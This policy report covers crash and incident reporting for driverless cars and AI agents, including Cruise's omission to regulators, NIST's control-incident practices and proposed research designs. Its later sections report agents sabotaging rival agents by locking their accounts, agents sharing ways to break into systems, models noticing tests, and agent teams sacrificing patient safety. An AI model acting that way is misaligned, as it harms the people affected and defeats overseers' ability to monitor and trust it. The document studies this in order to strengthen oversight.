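| Driver-monitoring module | Where the driver looked from 5 seconds before the crash to 1 second after, and one photograph of him |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash |
| First data feed to Ford | About 10 minutes of driving, ending five and a half minutes before the crash |
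| Second data feed to Ford | Alerts to the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and a last entry 6 seconds before it |

The driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The monitoring module showed that he had glanced at the road three times in the last five seconds, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. It also showed that the system had rated him as attentive throughout.

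The BlueCruise module should have stored camera images and what the sensors had detected. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented this. Federal rules govern what the airbag module records, but no rule requires a car to record data from its driver-assistance system.

A company must report a fatal crash to NHTSA, but the deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash. Ford's data feeds did not transmit signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

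The NTSB adopted its findings on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), 25 months after the first crash. It found that a brief glance at the road reset Ford's distraction timer, and recommended that Ford also count repeated short distractions. To reach other makers, it asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, standard recorded data and automatic crash notices in all new cars with such systems. The NTSB cannot order any of these changes, so other makers don't have to act on the findings until NHTSA writes a rule.

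### The UN data recorder

An ordinary event data recorder stores measurements such as speed just before and during a crash. The definition on EUR-Lex excludes audio and video. The UN rules for automated driving add a second device, the data storage system for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares this device to an aircraft's black box. The device logs time-stamped entries that investigators can use to work out who or what was in control, whether the driving system followed its fallback procedure, and when it braked or signalled.

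The new device also stores images, which the working group on recorders agreed to make mandatory. An April 2026 correction on GlobalAutoRegs sets the recording period from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it.

A recording that began seven seconds before impact would have been long enough at Tempe, where Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. But stopping the recording seven seconds after impact may be too soon, because a car can do further harm when it moves off again. A regulator could require the car to keep recording until it has parked or a person has taken charge of it. A recorder that responds only to collisions and hard braking would also miss some incidents. It would have saved no images when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that it was not facing an active school bus, because nobody was hit.

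Some details were still undecided in 2026. February notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) list fire-resistant storage as unresolved, so a battery fire might destroy the record of the crash that started it. The group had also put off deciding whether automated cars need the ordinary recorder as well. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* schedules the next two stages of work on ordinary recorders for March 2027 and November 2028. The Regulation that contains the new recorder will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the United Nations (2026) notice.

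### NHTSA's Standing General Order

NHTSA has required crash reports from named companies since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid a report because its system switched off at the last moment. The deadlines depend on the result of the crash:

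| Result | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, where the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
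| Less damage, where another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold and removed a one-day deadline for some reports. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and usually only one company has to report each crash. These changes, along with more efficient reporting, cut the estimated time companies spend on reporting from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

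The order runs until April 2028. Such data collection also needs separate federal approval, which was granted for three years in March 2023. NHTSA applied to reinstate that approval in May 2026. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to abandon because NHTSA would have to consult the public before repealing it.

### What the reports leave out

Crash reporting is uneven because companies differ in how much they know about their own cars. The NTSB found that makers differed widely in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them, and concluded that the database of driver-assistance crashes is probably incomplete. A maker with good data feeds can therefore look more dangerous than one that hears about crashes from the news. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to detect crashes if they have the technical ability. NHTSA replied that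 its definition of notice already covers information from any source. That is true, but the definition doesn't help when a company has arranged not to receive any information about crashes.

The reports also lack mileage, so nobody can use them to calculate a crash rate or see whether it is rising. A rising crash rate is an early warning, which NHTSA says the order is meant to provide. NHTSA also says that the order was not designed for comparing companies and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Requiring mileage in the reports would add little work. If the 67 companies with automated driving systems each spent two hours a month reporting it, the total burden would rise by about 8%.

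Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. These are the fields an outside engineer would most want to read. NHTSA also warns that several companies may have reported the same crash with conflicting details.

The biggest omission is events without a collision. Waymo would mostly not have had to report its illegal passes of school buses, its entries into closed freeway lanes or the gridlock during San Francisco's power cut. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a pattern NHTSA identified in July, in which cars obstructed emergency crews. Most of that behaviour would not count as a crash either. The $1,000 threshold also leaves out some warning signs. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind bumps it lightly, the company need not report it,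 even if this happens every week.

NHTSA refuses to require near-miss reports because of the burden. That objection is reasonable if every hard stop needs a two-hour report, since a large fleet may make thousands of hard stops. It is much weaker if companies submit monthly counts that their software could produce automatically, and write full reports only for a few serious categories, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance.

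### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the collision threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, as its fallback required, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

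At a meeting with regulators the next day, Cruise employees played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. California's DMV said that it saw only the footage up to the car's first stop, learned of the second movement from another agency, and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

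Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report published in January 2024, the firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. It said that Cruise had tried to play the whole video but had a poor internet connection, and that staff had decided to rely on the video rather than describe the dragging themselves. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's staff had meant to deceive them. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Regulators should treat an investigation that a company commissions into itself as evidence from an interested party, even when it is as critical as this one.

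The penalties were small:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also made Cruise report its mileage and software updates
- a $500,000 criminal fine

Losing the permits cost far more, because Cruise had to stop its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise had recorded the second movement, so a better recorder would not have solved this problem. The regulators depended on the company to show them the recording. A rule should require the company to send them the complete file, from before the first impact until the car's final stop, within the reporting deadline. The Standing General Order was useful afterwards because it made the omission an offence that NHTSA could punish.

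### Control incidents in software agents

Software agents have no equivalent of the Standing General Order. The closest is a set of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document's title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

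National Law Review (2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these define the task or keep people in charge. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Neither has to involve hacking. For example, an unauthorised payment or an unapproved message to an outsider can be a control incident.

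"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as a control incident. The distinction is sensible for researchers measuring how often agents exceed their orders unprompted, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to report. The victim suffers the same loss either way, and the developer may not know the cause for weeks. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, also criticises the exclusion. A mandatory rule should cover both kinds of event and let the developer classify them later.

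The practices fall into five phases:

1. Prepare: restrict what agents can reach, rehearse incidents, give outsiders a way to report problems, and start a run only when senior leaders accept its risk.
2. Detect: define each agent's limits, monitor it at several levels, and keep it away from the logs. Developers can also plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.
3. Respond: preserve the evidence, shut down the agent, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials it obtained.
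4. Recover: rebuild from a verified copy, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Report: inform the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

The evidence includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), the test environment, and time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter. Developers need all of this because an AI system may behave differently even under the same conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants raised this difficulty at a NIST workshop in May. The practices also include keeping records of rejected actions, such as a blocked attempt to open a file. These records are an easy way to collect near misses, since they show what the agent would have done without the block. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks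 by models from a different family, because an agent's explanation of its own actions can be false.

The reports go to four kinds of recipient, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and National Law Review describe:

| Recipient | What the developer shares | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent compromised, including any it only passed through | Notice of the incident, with timelines and transcripts for their response teams | Not under the practices |
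| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever existing cybersecurity law requires | Yes, where the law applies |
| NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre | Control incidents and near misses, with an explanation of the agent's actions | No |
| The public | Details, as early as feasible | Only where another law requires it |

"As early as feasible" allows long delays. The TechRadar article reports that, in two of the 2026 incidents in which models entered real systems, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. A regulator could start by making the first and third rows compulsory, with reports due within five days of discovery, as for serious car crashes. The remaining practices can stay voluntary while NIST revises its general guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for one part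 on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions.

### Confidential reports and separate investigators

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

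The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

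A similar service for autonomous systems could take reports from remote workers, safety drivers, engineers and firefighters. It would cover the near misses that the Standing General Order omits, including those a company would prefer not to count. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where many airlines fly the same aircraft, because perhaps only three people at one company saw a particular failure. The service would sometimes have to delay a report or combine it with others before publishing.

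Aviation also separates the investigator from the regulator. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. The NTSB can also criticise the regulator. In the Ford case, it blamed inconsistent crash data on inaction by NHTSA and the Department of Transportation, a conclusion NHTSA would have been unlikely to reach in its own investigation.

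Independent investigators can still need the company's help. The NTSB relied on Ford to retrieve and decrypt data from two of the modules. A regulator should require manufacturers to store crash data in a format that investigators can read themselves. No standing body investigates incidents involving software agents, so developers choose their own investigators, as Anthropic did with METR.

### Trade secrets, blame and privacy

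Companies argue that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets. A description of how the software weighs two hazards might do so, but a rival would probably learn little from a version number or the fact that a car dragged someone. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but wants a strong presumption that the facts of a crash on a public road are public. NHTSA says that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential material, even to state governments. It could avoid much of the problem by asking companies to describe what happened in a public report and explain why in a separate, confidential one.

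Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes a more ambitious proposal to put recorders in every autonomous system, including robot lawnmowers, and have companies publish the data. Its supporters expected outside analysts to find improvements that other makers could use. They preferred pressure from insurers, courts and customers to a government mandate. The Ford crash gives some reason to doubt that this pressure is enough. No law required either the driver-monitoring module or the BlueCruise module to record anything, and only the first did. The BlueCruise module may have lost power, in which case a mandate would help only if it also required the recorder to survive a crash.

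A more serious objection is that fear of blame discourages companies from putting hazards in writing. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report mistakes promptly and punishing those who hide them. The same principle could apply to companies. A near miss reported on time would not by itself lead to a penalty, while an omission like Cruise's would bring a heavier penalty than the incident itself. Reporting should not shield a company from liability for harm, because injured people still need compensation.

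Recorders also collect information about people who never agreed to it. A driverless car's images show faces and number plates, Ford's module photographed the driver, and an agent's logs may contain customers' messages. A car can limit this by continually overwriting its images and saving them only after a trigger. Investigators can use the originals under strict access rules and publish only a description. For example, the law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, so it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Limiting what agent logs retain is harder, because developers may need to keep them for months before anyone notices an incident. Developers should at least remove passwords and unrelated customer data when they archive the logs.

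### The minimum report

A mandatory report needs few fields. Most of them apply to any autonomous system:

| Field | Driverless car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software release and date of installation | Model version, and versions of the tools and instructions around it |
| Conditions | Place, road type, weather, and whether the car was inside its operating domain | Task, permissions, and whether the agent stayed within them |
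| Control | Whether the software, a person on board or a remote worker was in control, and any remote instructions | Whether a person approved the action, and any sign of an attacker |
| Sequence | Every movement until the car finally stopped | Every action until somebody stopped the agent, including blocked attempts |
| Outcome | Injuries, damage, obstruction, or what nearly happened | Data lost, systems entered, money moved, or what nearly happened |
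| Discovery | When and how the company learned of the event | The same |
| Evidence | Where the complete recording is, and who can read it | Where the logs and the saved model are, and who can read them |
| Exposure, reported monthly | Miles by release and road type, and encounters with listed hazards such as school buses | Tasks by version and type, and the number that allowed irreversible actions |

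The company should send the first seven fields within five days for serious events and correct them as it learns more. It should report exposure in a separate monthly return, which it must file even if it had no incidents.

The version and exposure fields are most useful together, because a new release can have more near misses than the old one simply by driving more miles.

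## What research to commission

Regulators need research to find out which failures are still to come and whether the practices they require prevent any of them, because incident reports cover only failures that have already happened. Companies have little reason to pay for much of this research.

### What earlier agendas asked

Researchers have been listing the open questions for more than a decade. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) named eight projects for American aviation and called four of them especially urgent and difficult: setting limits on the behaviour of systems that adapt, operating aircraft without continuous human oversight, making better use of simulation, and certifying the resulting systems. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers through cities without continuous oversight. Certification is still unsolved, since aviation's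 draft standard for learned components covers only models that don't change in use, and only in less critical functions.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, found that the United States had no national research programme on assuring the safety of autonomous systems. It proposed a network of institutes to run one. It also criticised the lack of clear requirements for engineers to verify a system against. The UN rules of June 2026 set some requirements, but no strict numerical ones.

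Smith's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* sets out six groups of questions from regulators for a University of York programme. One group covers how safety cases apply to autonomous systems, which the UN rules have now settled legally for cars. Another covers how to evaluate new methods of finding hazards, which is still an open question.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) asked for secure ways to give outside testers access to AI models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers now agree that this is possible, but companies have been slow to do it. The gap between test results and real use has not been closed. Both editions leave out policy research, and the 2026 edition also leaves out self-driving cars, so a road regulator needs a research programme of its own.

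### Estimating what nobody has seen

A regulator can estimate how much is missing from its incident records by applying the Good–Turing method to them.

Suppose a regulator sorts 40 incident reports by type, and 12 of them are the only report of their type. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about 12/40, or 30%. This estimate comes from treating a randomly chosen report as if it were the next incident. Its type is missing from the other 39 reports only if it is one of the 12, and the chance of that is 12 in 40. If a longer record has 10 such reports out of 200, the estimate falls to 5%.

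With only 40 incidents, the estimate is rough. If five other types appear twice each, the usual 95% interval runs from about 9% to 51%. The regulator can also estimate how many new types the next 40 incidents will bring. An extension of the method adds up the types seen an odd number of times and subtracts those seen an even number of times. If the 40 reports consist of 12 types seen once, five seen twice, two seen three times and one seen 12 times, the estimate is 12 − 5 + 2 − 1, or about eight new types.

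The result depends on how the regulator defines a type of incident. Some of Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a software conflict, and one passed one because a remote worker gave a wrong answer. Those are one type if the regulator sorts by outcome and two if it sorts by cause. A sensible rule is to put two incidents in the same type only if a single repair would have prevented both. The regulator should adopt the rule before counting, because finer categories produce more types with a single incident.

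The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, so it fails when the system changes. Even a perfect record of Waymo's incidents up to July 2025 would have given no warning of the release that August. The regulator can start a new count after each major release, but it will then have few incidents to estimate from.

It also fails when incidents go unnoticed. A register that contains only crashes will never include cars that block ambulances without hitting anything, however long the regulator keeps it. Counting many incidents from the same event separately also distorts the estimate. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times during San Francisco's power cut. If the regulator added each stop to the 40 reports, the estimate would fall from 30% to less than 1%, although nobody would have learned anything about other dangers. The regulator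 should count the power cut as one incident.

A regulator also can't use the estimate to judge severity. A 5% chance of a new type of failure could mean a scraped bumper or a whole fleet driving into deep water. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep a fleet small and search harder, but a low one is not enough to justify expansion.

### Failures shared by every copy

Identical copies share their faults, but much less is known about how often systems with different designs fail together. This matters whenever a company relies on a backup. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they will both miss about one pedestrian in a million. If a tenth of their misses coincide, they will both miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

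*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises a 2024 seminar of engineers and researchers. The participants did not know whether several unreliable learned components could be combined into one reliable system, or how to identify failures with a common cause. They warned against claiming that two components are diverse without proof that they differ enough.

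A laboratory could measure how often two pedestrian detectors miss the same person by running 100,000 recorded street scenes, each with one pedestrian, through both. If each detector missed one pedestrian in 1,000, it would miss about 100. Detectors that fail independently would almost never miss the same one, so even ten shared misses would be clear evidence of a common weakness. Several companies would have to contribute, because they hold the scenes and the software. A regulator could use the result to decide whether to require that a backup detector use a different kind of sensor or come from a different supplier.

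Software agents can also cause trouble by all making the same reasonable choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents building a game together, 18 of which gave their code branch the same name. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

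In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between roads. A one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In a mixed group, the 15 agents averaged 80 minutes and the five humans averaged 44.

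A little randomness may help groups of agents use more of the available capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each of nine agents a different private number raised the average number of jobs completed, out of eight, from 6.00 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number helped one model much less and made the other do worse. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

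These experiments probably exaggerate the problem, because the agents had nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories. A better study would give 100 copies of a model the instructions and files of 100 real customers, present them with the same event, such as a bank's website failing, and count how many take the same action. Model suppliers and their customers have the necessary data. If most copies still act alike, a regulator could require suppliers to release updates in stages, or require critical services to use more than one family of models.

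### Harm from many systems interacting

A group of agents can do harm even if each one behaves well alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. They used five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

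The teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

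Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The adjustment is also only statistical, so runs in which an agent fixed the problem may have differed in other ways.

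The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one agent the job of making the whole system safe, with authority to change anyone's code. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

In that study, the whole team worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. It compared these teams with a single agent serving all the users, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models from three companies. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in each team could message each other.

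| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent for each user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic | 84.3% of urgent cases handled properly | 70.5% | An instruction not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives, which raised the figure to about 95% |
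| Group meals and trips | Met one user's special request about twice as often as the team | About half as often | Blocking the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages |

The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing task, many agents in large teams never did anything. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In the meals and trips task, other agents almost always sent the special request to the agent making the purchase, but it arrived in time in only 47–67% of cases. Letting only a lead agent complete the purchase made almost no difference there, although a lead had helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other.

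A regulator should therefore not yet require a lead agent in every system. It could instead require companies to compare their chosen arrangement of agents with a single agent on the same tasks, and to explain any loss of safety.

Agents with conflicting instructions may sabotage each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Every model it tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by locking their accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In a real incident, OpenAI's agents used a message board to share ways of breaking into systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

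The next study should use agents that come from several suppliers and work for different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, provides a framework for such cases. The data are hard to assemble because each company logs only its own agent. The platform where the agents meet, such as a booking site or a code repository, often has the fullest record, so a regulator may need powers over platforms as well as developers. An equivalent study of self-driving cars would put two companies' cars and a fire engine in one narrow street on a closed track, with the companies' remote staff taking part.

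### Behaviour in tests and in use

Test results would be much more useful if regulators knew how far to discount them. Suppose a company's simulations predict one illegal pass for every 10,000 stopped school buses. In the next 30,000 encounters on the road, its cars make 15 illegal passes instead of the predicted three. Allowing for chance, the true rate is about three to eight times the prediction. If other software releases show a similar ratio, the regulator could make the limit in simulation eight times stricter. It would have to measure the ratio separately for floods or construction zones, which a simulator may reproduce better or worse than encounters with school buses.

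The study would compare the test results for each release with the number of failures and encounters after that release went into service. Companies already have both sets of data but rarely publish them together. The study also needs a record of how the company ran each test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that reports on AI tests state the system's version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success.

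Software agents are also harder to test because a model may recognise that it is being tested. When the testing group Apollo Research examined a Claude 4.6 model, the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. This happened so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's real behaviour. Researchers can measure this effect by preparing each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one copied closely from a customer's real work. If, for example, the model misuses an access token in 2% of the obvious tests and 6% of the realistic ones, the obvious tests understate the rate of misuse threefold. Suppliers and their business customers hold the real tasks, and would have to remove personal details before sharing them. The results could change how far a safety case may rely on laboratory tests.

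### New places and new tasks

Some dangers appear only after a system moves to a new city or a customer uses it for a new kind of work. Drug companies deal with a similar problem by testing a medicine on a few people before testing it on many, and the Singapore researchers recommend the same kind of field trial for AI.

The size of the first stage depends on how rare a danger the regulator wants to catch. The cars must drive about 300,000 miles to have a 95% chance of meeting a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 miles, which would take 50 cars 30 days at 200 miles a day each. But a trial in June will not include snow, and 50 cars will not overwhelm the remote staff in a power cut as 1,000 might. The company has to look for such dangers through drills or longer trials.

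A regulator could also test how well companies and firefighters predict these dangers. Before a launch, the company and the local fire service would each submit a sealed list of the hazards they expect. Six months later, researchers would compare both lists with the company's incident records and the city's emergency call records, which would reveal incidents the company missed. If the company's list omitted eight of the 20 types of incident that occurred and the firefighters had named five of those eight, the regulator would have good grounds to require firefighters to take part in hazard analysis.

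Nobody can list in advance every task that customers will give a general-purpose agent, so researchers have to watch for new uses. Public complaints can give an early warning. The Singapore researchers cite a study of an online forum about ChatGPT, in which posts about emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. By searching its own usage records, a supplier could spot new kinds of task sooner than outsiders could. The findings could change when the supplier has to repeat its safety tests. At present it might repeat them only for a new model, but a sudden rise in medical or financial tasks might be just as good a reason.

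### Whether required practices work

Researchers can test a safety practice in three ways, which suit different circumstances.

A staggered start gives a fair comparison if the order is random. Suppose 12 companies form three groups of four, which adopt a practice at months 0, 6 and 12. Researchers compare four companies that have adopted it with eight that have not for the first six months, then eight with four for the next six. Anything that affects all the companies at once, such as a hard winter, affects both sides of the comparison. However, 12 companies are very few, and one of them may do most of the driving. The design suits software agents better, because a supplier may have thousands of business customers. The supplier could show a randomly chosen half of them a plain warning before any irreversible command, and compare how much data the two halves lose over three months.

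Randomised audits can show whether companies follow a rule at all. Regulators tend to inspect companies after complaints, so the companies they inspect are probably worse than average. Suppose a regulator instead picks 40 of 200 agent suppliers at random and finds that 10 have no working way to revoke an agent's credentials. It can then estimate that roughly 14% to 40% of all suppliers have the same defect. If it waits a year before auditing the others, it can also see whether the audited suppliers have fewer incidents than the others during that year. The pollution regulator in Gujarat similarly used a lottery to test its new rules for auditors.

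Planting known faults, as companies can do to test human supervisors, is also the quickest way to test whether safety cases help reviewers. Suppose reviewers without a safety case find 50% of the planted faults, and the regulator wants to know whether a safety case would raise that to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation gives the number of faults each group must examine:

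16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two detection rates, 0.6, and d is the difference between them, 0.2, which gives 96 faults in each group. If each reviewer examines ten faults, the results are not fully independent, because a good reviewer will find most of them and a poor one few. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, each group needs 1.9 times as many faults, or about 180. The study therefore needs 18 reviewers in each group, and a regulator could recruit them within months.

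Counting accidents would take far longer. To detect a 20% reduction in injury crashes with the same confidence, researchers would need about 350 such crashes among the cars without the practice. At Waymo's current crash rate and mileage, that would take about five years, even if half the fleet adopted the practice and half did not.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by copying defects from past recalls, such as a safety case that relies on tests of an older release. They should also check later whether companies whose reviewers find more planted faults have fewer recalls. Until someone has checked this, a good result is evidence of better reviewing but not of fewer injuries.

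The regulator has most of what it needs for all three designs, because it decides when rules start, whom to inspect and which documents reviewers see. It has to plan the study before the rule takes effect. The results could lead it to extend, rewrite or repeal almost any practice it requires.

### Which studies to fund first

The National Research Council ranked its projects by urgency and difficulty. A regulator with a limited budget should rank studies by the decisions they could change. For each study, the regulator should write down what it would do without the result and which result would change that decision. It should then estimate how likely that result is and how much the better decision would be worth. The study in the earlier worked example was valuable because its result could have ended a useless rule.

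The figures in this table are invented. The last column is the chance of changing the rule times the gain, divided by the cost.

| Study | Rule it could change | Cost ($ million) | Chance that it changes the rule | Gain if it does ($ million) | Expected gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare failure rates in tests and on the road | How strict the pass marks are | 1 | 50% | 60 | $30 |
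| Plant faults in safety cases | Whether companies must write one | 0.3 | 30% | 20 | $20 |
| Compare sealed hazard lists in new cities | Who takes part in hazard analysis | 0.5 | 20% | 25 | $10 |
| Test teams of agents from several suppliers | Whether a team needs a safety lead | 2 | 40% | 30 | $6 |
| Run the same scenes through different detectors | Whether a backup needs a different design | 5 | 25% | 80 | $4 |

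With $6 million, the regulator could pay for the top four studies, which together cost $3.8 million and have an expected gain of $53 million. The two studies with the largest expected gains, in the first and last rows, would use the whole budget for an expected gain of $50 million. The probabilities are guesses, so the regulator should check whether changing them changes the order. The comparison of tests and roads would still come second if its chance of changing the rule were only 25%.

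A study that could not change any decision scores zero by this method. Results must also arrive before the decision is made. If a rule expires in month 36, a study that ends in month 40 cannot help the regulator decide whether to renew it. Some work has to come first because other studies depend on it. For example, comparing test results with performance on the road requires counts of miles and encounters for each release.

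The method undervalues basic research. In 2014 the National Research Council wanted a way to set firm limits on what a learned system will do. This might improve any rule in the table, but nobody can say which one or when. A regulator could set aside perhaps a fifth of its budget for basic research and let researchers propose the topics.

### Data, money and independence

Companies hold most of the data for these studies and have reasons not to share them. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the industry tends to treat its training data as a competitive advantage. Researchers often do not need a copy, because they can send their analysis to the company's computers and take away only the totals, while an independent technician checks that the company ran it on the complete records. For AI models, the 2026 Singapore researchers describe an arrangement that hides the model's parameters from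 the tester and the tests from the developer. A regulator could make such access a condition of a permit. The company could have 30 days to identify trade secrets in a draft of the study, but no power to stop publication.

Money is the other obstacle, and Paliskara and colleagues say that most researchers cannot yet afford experiments like theirs. A single run of 74 of the scenarios they used, with Opus 5 teams, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Running every arrangement once, one after another, takes about 370 hours.

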